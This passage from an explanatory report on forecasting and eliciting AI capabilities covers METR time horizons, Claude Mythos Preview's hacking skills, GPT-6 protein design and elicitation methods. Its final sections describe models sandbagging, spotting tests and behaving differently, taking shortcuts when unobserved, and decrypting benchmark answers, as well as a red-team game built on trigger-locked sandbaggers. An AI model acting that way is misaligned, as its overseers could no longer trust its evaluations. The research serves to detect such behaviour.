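To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, the researchers estimate the few numbers from its training compute. Within each family of models, these numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, although some families gain more from the same compute than others. The method works across different training recipes, and the researchers used it to predict correctly, from weaker models, how GPT-4 would do on tasks that require an agent to use tools. It still needs some existing models to score above chance on the task, because a curve fitted only to chance-level scores could start rising at any point. A related approach, prediction from ability profiles, starts from the demands of each task.

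When every available model performs at chance on a task, fine-tuning can help predict when the skill will emerge. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning on a task makes the skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more training examples lower the threshold further. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, recorded where the skill appeared each time, and fitted a curve to the results. They extended the curve to almost no fine-tuning to estimate how large an ordinary model would have to be to show the skill.

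The method was tested on four benchmarks where larger models were already known to succeed. In the best cases, it correctly predicted whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the skill. That is a short range, considering that the largest GPT-3 model took more than a thousand times as much compute as the smallest. The method also needs training examples for the task, so developers can apply it only to dangers they have already identified.

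All three methods assume that progress depends mainly on scale. Developers also change their data, their reinforcement learning and the tools they give a model, and any of these can change how performance varies with scale. Measuring progress by loss, or by the closely related perplexity, accounts for some of these changes but does not show which skills will follow.

### Trends in the length of tasks

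Another approach is to measure the length of the tasks that the best systems can complete, regardless of how developers built them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks that ranged from a few seconds to many hours. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. Task length here means the time a person takes, and the agent may finish much sooner.

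For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, the horizon was about 50 minutes. Across the leading models since 2019, it had doubled roughly every seven months. The researchers noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, and the doubling time for the most recent models appeared closer to four months. Getting from 50 minutes to a working month of 167 hours requires about 7.6 doublings, which would take four and a half years at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster one.

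A year later, METR could check the forecast against Claude Opus 4.6. The long-run seven-month trend implied a horizon of a little under three hours, and the faster four-month trend implied almost seven. METR's first estimate was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The seven-month trend had clearly been too slow, but the four-month trend was compatible with the result. The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

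The time horizon is an average over a particular mix of tasks, most of them in software, so it is better for forecasting general progress than for forecasting any specific skill. A 50% success rate is also a poor measure of reliability. In the 2025 data, the tasks that an agent could complete 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those it could complete 50% of the time.

### Claude Mythos Preview

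Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, shows how well such forecasts work for a dangerous skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is strikingly good at computer security. It reportedly acquired this skill without any training on security tasks.

Anthropic had some warning, according to the model's system card, because early signs during training pointed to very strong general abilities. The company was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting its staff use an early version widely. Staff got access on 24 February 2026. Testing then showed how far the model's abilities extended to hacking. It could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them on its own.

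*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is an outside review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It separates finding a flaw from exploitation, which is turning a known flaw into a working attack. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the leading models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

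Some critics argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at hacking. Epoch AI traces part of this disagreement to an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received was much stronger, but several of the benchmarks first used for the comparison were too easy to show the difference.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, because Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark that measured this skill and was still hard enough. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch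 AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

The pattern resembles the 20-step example. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one. The UK government's AI Security Institute saw something similar. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that progress on self-contained hacking puzzles continued, while results on simulated attacks with many steps improved significantly. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all 10. Steady gains on the individual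 steps could produce this result, though nobody has measured the steps separately. The sample is also small, and a model that fails all 10 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%.

Hacking as a whole was therefore not emergent in Mythos Preview, because earlier models already scored well above chance on many security tests. Completing a long attack without help comes closer to the definition. The first section classed the skill as unintended but anticipated, so the surprise was mostly in the timing, since Epoch AI's trend line would not have reached the same level until around the end of 2026.

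Even predictions of when capabilities will arrive depend on which inputs a forecaster counts. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator thezvi argues that the model was on trend, given the time that had passed and its larger size. He thinks the real change was that developers could increase size again. A forecast based only on dates assumes that inputs such as size keep growing at their usual pace, so it will fail to predict the gains when a developer suddenly increases them much faster. Anthropic judged that the model's general gains were above its previous trend, and attributed them to factors other than AI speeding up the company's research.

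Later models soon passed this level. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the harder benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, up from 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Since no model can score above 100%, ExploitBench is no longer useful for the next forecast.

### Protein design by GPT-6

Researchers usually design new proteins with specialised models trained on biological data. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it can attach to. Many drugs work by attaching, or binding, to a particular protein in the body.

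凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports laboratory tests of small proteins designed to bind to five targets. In the first round, GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported 19%, though a fair comparison would need the same targets and selection process.

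In the second round, the task was to write new sequences for existing structures. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 still bound (70%), as did 179 of 272 redesigned pieces of five antibody drugs (66%). These rates are higher partly because the starting structures already worked.

The first round therefore tested GPT-6.2 together with specialised models. It shows that the combination can produce proteins that bind and that GPT-6.2 can contribute usable shapes, but not how often GPT-6.2 would succeed if it also had to write the sequences and pick the candidates. The computer-based evidence covers the general models on their own. On MotifBench, which asks for a protein built around a given structural feature, 43.7% of designs by an unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2.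 Those designs have not yet been tested in a laboratory.

It is harder to tell what OpenAI intended here than it was for Codex. According to らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), a Japanese summary that quotes the announcement, OpenAI says the models' written reasoning suggests that they draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. That is consistent with a skill assembled from general knowledge, but also with developers having included protein problems in the training. OpenAI must have expected some success by the time it paid for laboratory tests, but that doesn't show what it expected before training.

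These results also don't establish that protein design is an emergent capability. GPT-6.2 scores well above chance, which is close to zero because a random chain of amino acids almost never binds to a chosen target. Establishing emergence would also require scores from smaller or earlier GPT models on the same tasks. If they scored near zero on MotifBench, the capability would be emergent, but if their scores rose gradually towards GPT-6.2's, OpenAI could have predicted it.

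## Eliciting a system's best performance

A failed test is good evidence that a system lacks an ability only if the tester first tried to bring that ability out, which is called elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide for outside testers, describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a trained model's abilities so that a test measures them at the level relevant to its purpose. The guide is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that was previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

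The elicitation gap is the difference between the best performance a model could reach within a budget B and the performance a test observed:

gap(B) = S\*(B) − S_obs

The budget can be an amount of money, time or tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks with a plain prompt, and 38% after a tester spends a week improving the prompt and tools. If the improvement holds up on fresh tasks, the gap in the original test was at least 8 percentage points and may have been much larger. S\*(B) is the maximum over every combination of prompt, tools, sampling and training that fits the budget, and nobody can try them all. Testers can measure S_obs but can only estimate S\*(B), usually by finding a lower bound.

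METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, treats an agent's score as a function of what the tester spends. If the score levels off, the tester can report that level. If it keeps rising, any single score depends on how much the tester spent. Spending should include everything the task uses, such as the cost of running an experiment. An agent may also plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, so stopping a week-long run after a day does not show what the agent would have achieved if it had known it had only a day.

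### Gains without expensive retraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared elicitation methods by asking how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. They calculated this "compute-equivalent gain" as follows:

1. Take the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Take its performance with the enhancement, such as a calculator or a better prompt.
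3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to match this.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and maths, it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. Fine-tuning it to use tools therefore improved its results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

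| Method | Gain, as a multiple of training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
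| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | 80 |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues surveyed methods for improving a model after its initial training, and found that most of them improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They ran no experiments of their own and put little confidence in any single figure, since the papers they drew on often gave only a lower limit. The gains are also mostly limited to certain tasks, as when a calculator helps with arithmetic, whereas more training tends to help with almost everything. The models studied are now old, and developers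 have since built chain-of-thought reasoning and tool use into their products, so testers today should expect smaller gains from adding them.

### Prompts, samples and longer reasoning

The easiest method is to improve the prompt, which needs only the access that any user has. A tester can clarify the instructions, tell the model to break the task into parts, or include a few solved examples. Small differences in wording can matter. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The paper also suggests a limit on what should count as elicitation. A tester who wants to know whether a model can translate French words can reasonably ask it to imitate a professional translator, but pasting a French–English dictionary into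 the prompt would not count, because the prompt would then supply the ability.

Another method, which takes more compute, is to generate several answers and choose one. The tester can pick the most common answer, use a second model to rate them, or run an automatic check such as a unit test. This also needs only ordinary access, but the gain depends on how good the selection is. METR's review quotes results for AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming system, whose accuracy rose from near zero on the first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. It also quotes a finding by Brown and colleagues that, without an automatic check, picking the most common answer or using a model to rate answers stops helping after several hundred samples, because the user can't identify the correct answer even though it may be among them.

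The pass@k score does not reflect this problem, because any success counts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses pass@k to compare one long attempt with ten short ones that use the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the tokens among ten attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, it raised the average only from 63% to 65%, and the three newest models did better with one long attempt.

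Longer reasoning uses the extra tokens within a single attempt. The model works through more steps, checks its answer and revises it. The tester needs control over the token limit and, for many recent models, the reasoning effort setting. McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers to the same question, which added 6 points to the first submission's score on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 when they did not.

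Even without feedback, the researchers counted a question as solved if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The feedback is realistic for a programmer who can run the code, but less so for someone asking an open-ended question to learn the answer.

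### Tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning

To use a scaffold, the tester needs a model that can call tools and a secure computing environment to run them in. METR (2024) measured how much a better scaffold improves performance on 195 tasks, including fixing servers, writing programs and answering research questions. The simplest scaffold let GPT-4 run commands and Python code. METR then added tools for browsing, editing files and planning, along with a fine-tuned version of the model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

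A poor scaffold can also hide an ability. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. In February, METR (2026) tested whether commercial products, which their developers optimise for particular models, do better than its own general-purpose scaffolds. It found no statistically significant difference for either Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, or OpenAI's Codex. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in a simple METR scaffold 50.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold 14.5% of the time.

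One likely reason is that people usually supervise these products. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to reply. The comparison suggests that switching between competent scaffolds improves performance little on METR's tasks, though a scaffold designed for those tasks might do better.

Fine-tuning, whether on demonstrations of good answers or with rewards, can bring out abilities that no known prompt does. In METR's 2024 experiment, the pretrained version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of tasks with the simplest scaffold, and the version OpenAI had trained further succeeded on 30%. That 25-point gain was much larger than the 8 points METR itself achieved, and similar to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained version, so better prompting might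 have closed part of the gap.

Fine-tuning also needs the most access. METR could use only OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which offered training on demonstrations and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. An outside tester in that position can't rule out that someone with the full weights would get much better performance from the model.

### Larger computing budgets

Recent work has focused on how results change with the number of tokens a model can use. McFadyen and colleagues let six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 use many more tokens than testers normally allow, and had the models summarise their earlier work when their context windows were nearly full.

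| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the researchers less than doubled budgets that were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. The gains on Humanity's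 Last Exam and FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

The evidence is strongest for hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, a security company. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an ordinary user could afford one.

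Each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens was a twentyfold increase. If that pattern continued, an equal gain would require another twentyfold increase, to 1 billion. The number of tokens needed for further gains therefore grows very quickly, even if each doubling keeps adding the same amount.

Token budgets also affect time horizon estimates. AISI measures the horizon at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, this horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A low limit mainly cuts off long tasks. AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it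 with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Low token limits can lead evaluators to underestimate progress as well as ability, because newer models tend to make better use of extra tokens. Among models from the past year, AISI's time-horizon trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, and less by using fewer tokens.

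Researchers disagree about how far gains from additional inference compute continue. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau for seven models in two simulated attacks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found a plateau in every release period it examined. METR's February test is consistent with a plateau, since quadrupling Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon of Opus 4.5 on software and research tasks.

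Part of the disagreement may come from how the agents spent the tokens. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* reports that on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, a single attempt usually levels off over time, but the best result from a growing number of attempts kept improving. A real user could get this gain because agents can see their scores on most of these tasks while they work, so a simple program could run many attempts and keep the best.

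A large budget also has no effect if the agent doesn't use it. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model, but several stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tended to score higher, so these agents might do better if the tester told them to keep working.

Testers still have to choose a spending limit for each attempt. Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds 1% of the time when each attempt costs $1, 40% of the time at $10 and 45% at $30. The cost per success is then $100, $25 and about $67. A user who wants value for money would choose the $10 limit, but a tester looking for the agent's best performance would choose $30 or more.

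### Models with a hidden ability

Researchers can measure the full elicitation gap only if they already know what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues arranged this by training "password-locked" models. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write good code when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the results with the model's score when it had the password. They repeated this for maths, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code.

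Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked best. On tasks that require a long answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information than a complete solution. Fine-tuning recovered only part of the performance on explaining code errors, where the model seemed unable to imitate the reference explanations well.

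The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used a weaker model's answers as demonstrations, the locked model did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below its hidden level of ability, however many answers they added. This is a problem for testing the most capable systems, because people and older models may both be unable to demonstrate what a new model can do.

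When they used no demonstrations, the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers. In one version, they had the model write 640 solutions, trained it on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors, but worked poorly for maths. The locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved maths problems correctly, so there were few correct solutions to reward.

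The differences between password-locked models and real ones mostly suggest that these experiments overstate how well fine-tuning would bring out a real model's hidden abilities. A password-locked model has a simple switch, whereas a real model may fail for reasons that depend on the context in complicated ways. The researchers had also trained the strong behaviour specifically, which may have made it easier to bring out. In a small experiment with simple functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked later, though the number was still small.

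Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect the lock against clever prompts, so their models are a poor test of prompting. Their experiments only concern abilities that some prompt could bring out, so they do not show how much tools would add. They also don't cover a developer who deliberately makes a model resist fine-tuning.

### Overfitting and teaching new skills

Heavy elicitation can produce a high score without revealing a real ability. If a tester tries enough prompts, one of them will do well by luck. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, and the tester tries each on a different set of 100 questions. The best of them will score about 59% on average, so a tester who reports that score will overstate the true success rate by about 9 points.

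The solution is to measure the final score on tasks that played no part in the tuning. The International Network calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing a benchmark into three sets with no questions in common:

- a handful of questions, perhaps two to five, for exploring how the model behaves
- 70–80% of the questions for adjusting prompts and settings
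- 20–30% for the final score, which the tester does not look at until the adjustments are finished

This protection makes the final score less precise. A benchmark with 100 questions leaves about 25 for the final score. At a true success rate of 50%, the margin of error on 25 questions is about 20 points either way, so the tester could easily miss a real improvement of 10 points. The network notes that the percentages are only a starting point and that a large benchmark can reserve a greater share for the final test.

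The other version of the objection is that fine-tuning may teach the model a skill it did not have. Fresh tasks can't rule this out, because a model that has learned a new skill will pass new questions too. Limiting the training data helps, since one demonstration can show a model what kind of answer to give but cannot teach it to program. Training on one subject and testing on another also helps. Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model's programming and maths together, and found that demonstrations in one usually restored performance in both. Maths solutions could not have taught the model to write code, so the ability must have been there already. It would be much harder to tell whether a model already had an ability if it had been trained on tens of thousands of demonstrations from the subject being tested.

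The distinction between skills a model already has and skills added by fine-tuning matters for some claims about capability but not others. A tester who wants to know what a model can already do should keep the fine-tuning data small. But if the model's weights are public and the question is what someone could do with it, the tester should also count any skill a user could easily add.

### Budgets for realistic users

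A score that takes a billion tokens and a team of specialists to reach shows little about what a lone amateur could do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends matching the test to the people of concern, who differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. Measuring performance at several budgets helps show both what is widely accessible and what a well-funded group could achieve.

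Developers can also have a skilled red team with generous resources try to get a model to do something harmful. If the team fails, less capable users probably can't succeed either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that scaffolds and training methods may improve after the test, so later users could get more from the model than the red team did. This is a particular problem for models with public weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them. To allow for such improvements, Davidson and colleagues and METR both recommend a safety margin, so that protective measures begin before a model reaches the level considered dangerous.

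### Official guidance

The International Network recommends that testers record every setting they tried, including rejected ones, and explain their final choice. They should report the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, how they combined the results, and whether the model's safeguards were on. They should also name the provider that ran the model, since the same model's performance can vary between providers.

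Comparing models is difficult because a prompt that suits one may suit another badly. The network's answer is to always use the same scoring rules, but to let prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. McFadyen and colleagues add that testers tracking progress over time should compare models at matched budgets, across a wide range of budgets.

Much of the network's guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark testing that uses the term "performance optimisation" for elicitation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and the network's guide still linked to the initial draft in July. Both the guide and the draft are voluntary. The guide leaves tests of agents largely to other publications,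 including the NIST draft and a protocol by METR, so it gives little guidance on designing scaffolds or setting token limits for long tasks.

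## Systems that perform below their ability in tests

Evaluators trying to elicit a model's abilities usually assume that it is trying to do well and only needs help. But a model might strategically perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, it could give wrong answers about dangerous chemistry so that its developer releases it with fewer safeguards. This possibility casts doubt only on low scores, because a genuine pass still proves that the model can do the task.

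### Four causes of a low score

If a model gets 20 of 100 questions right on a short-answer chemistry test, it may not know enough chemistry (inability), it may have declined to answer (refusal), the prompt or tools may have held it back (poor elicitation), or it may have deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

| Cause | What the answers look like | What would raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Inability** | Real attempts, with more errors on harder questions | Teaching the model chemistry |
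| **Refusal** | The model declines many questions | Removing the safeguards |
| **Poor elicitation** | Unfinished answers, wrong formats, slips in arithmetic | A better prompt, a calculator or a higher token limit |
| **Sandbagging** | Often like inability, sometimes with implausible errors or a written plan to fail | Changing what the model expects a high score to lead to, or training it on correct answers |

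Refusals are the easiest form of underperformance to spot. If a model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 20 of the other 30 right, it scores 20% overall but 67% on the questions it attempted, though it may have attempted only the easier ones. A tester can repeat the test on a version without safeguards. But in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn that training against open refusals could teach a model to underperform covertly.

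A tester can look for sandbagging by asking the same questions after different introductions. One introduction might tell the model that a high score will lead to restrictions on its use, and another that nothing depends on the result. If the model scores 20% after the first and 60% after the second, it can answer at least 60% of the questions. With 100 questions, a difference of less than about 11 points could easily be chance. Equal scores don't rule out sandbagging, since the model may not believe the introduction.

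Scores on multiple-choice tests can also give evidence of deliberate underperformance. With four options per question, a score of 20% is compatible with guessing. But guessing would produce a score of 10% or lower on 100 questions only about once in 7,000 tests, so such a score suggests that the model recognises the right answers and avoids them, or that the answer key is wrong. This check would miss a model that underperforms deliberately but takes care not to score that low.

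Even when the stakes clearly affect a model's score, its motive may be unclear. Researchers discussing *Why did my model do that* distinguish a model that underperforms because it wants to avoid the consequences for its own deployment from one that thinks the user wants to avoid them and is trying to help. Both models score too low, but only the first is pursuing an aim of its own.

### When a model recognises a test

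Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work, where human judges scored 0.996. On ordinary chats, the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77, and people scored 0.81.

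Larger models seem to be better at distinguishing tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues examined the internal activity of 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that this ability followed a power law in model size.

Recognising a test matters most when the test measures propensity. A test of whether an agent cheats when nobody is checking reveals little if the agent knows it is being checked. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave agents a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work, which took a couple of days, as very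 tentative.

A capability test is meant to measure a model's best performance, so a model that recognises the test and tries hard is doing what the tester wants. The problem is more often that the model tries too hard than that it underperforms. According to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 responded to BrowseComp, a test of web research, by looking for the benchmark's answers online and trying to decrypt them. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that the model kept referring to a "grader" on biology benchmarks, even when there was none, and spent much of its reasoning working out what the test's author wanted. Both behaviours are more likely to raise a score than to lower it.

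Evaluation awareness makes a capability score too low only if something also causes the model to do badly. The model might underperform to avoid restrictions, or a developer might have trained it to fool outside testers. Taylor and colleagues add that a developer could cause this by accident, if a shallow attempt to erase a dangerous skill only hides it.

### What developers and testers found in 2026

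Most of the recent evidence concerns how often models mention that they may be in a test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, recalls in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that an early model mentioned this in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. By late 2025, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 10–15% in Anthropic's behavioural audits. Apollo saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted its tests could provide much evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

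When a model mentions tests less often, it may still be recognising them. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. The second explanation is plausible because Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning them in its written reasoning.

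Developers can suppress a model's internal recognition of tests to check whether it affects behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, apparently for Opus 4.6, that describes this experiment. When the researchers suppressed an internal signal that separates tests from conversations, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more, though still less often than Sonnet 4.5.

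In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, studied Chinese models using a version of an Anthropic test in which a fictional scenario threatens a model's goals or continued operation. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the lab's measure of evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognised the scenario and adjusted its responses in most cases. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17%. These figures concern how models behave under threat, so they don't show that any model hid a skill.

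OpenAI found that its o3 model and later ones reasoned more about the test situation as reinforcement learning improved their capabilities. In December 2026, the company said its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents search for misbehaviour.

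However, recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for raised its success rate substantially if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong.

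The same confusion could lower the score on the imagined chemistry test. A model may decline questions it could answer because it mistakenly thinks the tester is checking whether it refuses dangerous requests. A clearer prompt might fix this.

Direct evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour is still limited. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* points out that most studies either use models that researchers trained to game tests, or cover only a narrow task or a single model family.

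### A blind exercise in finding sandbaggers

Earlier experiments, which Taylor and colleagues summarise, showed that models can lower their performance to match a weaker system's. That leaves open whether a tester could catch one doing so. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, investigated this with a game between two teams of three or four people:

1. A red team prepared five models. It trained two to sandbag on at least one test unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, as in password-locked models. The other three were honest, but some had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.
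2. The red team chose five tests, covering general reasoning, programming, hacking, science questions and noughts and crosses.
3. A blue team, which didn't know how the red team had made the models, spent 160 person-hours examining them. It could read their answers, try different prompts and inspect their internal activity.
4. The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models.

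To win, the blue team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each honest model. It also had to give clear evidence for its accusations.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cedar** | Sandbagged on many tests by imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
| **Oak** | Sandbagged only on hacking | 93% | 49% |
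| **Baobab** | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| **Maple** | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| **Yew** | Honest, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

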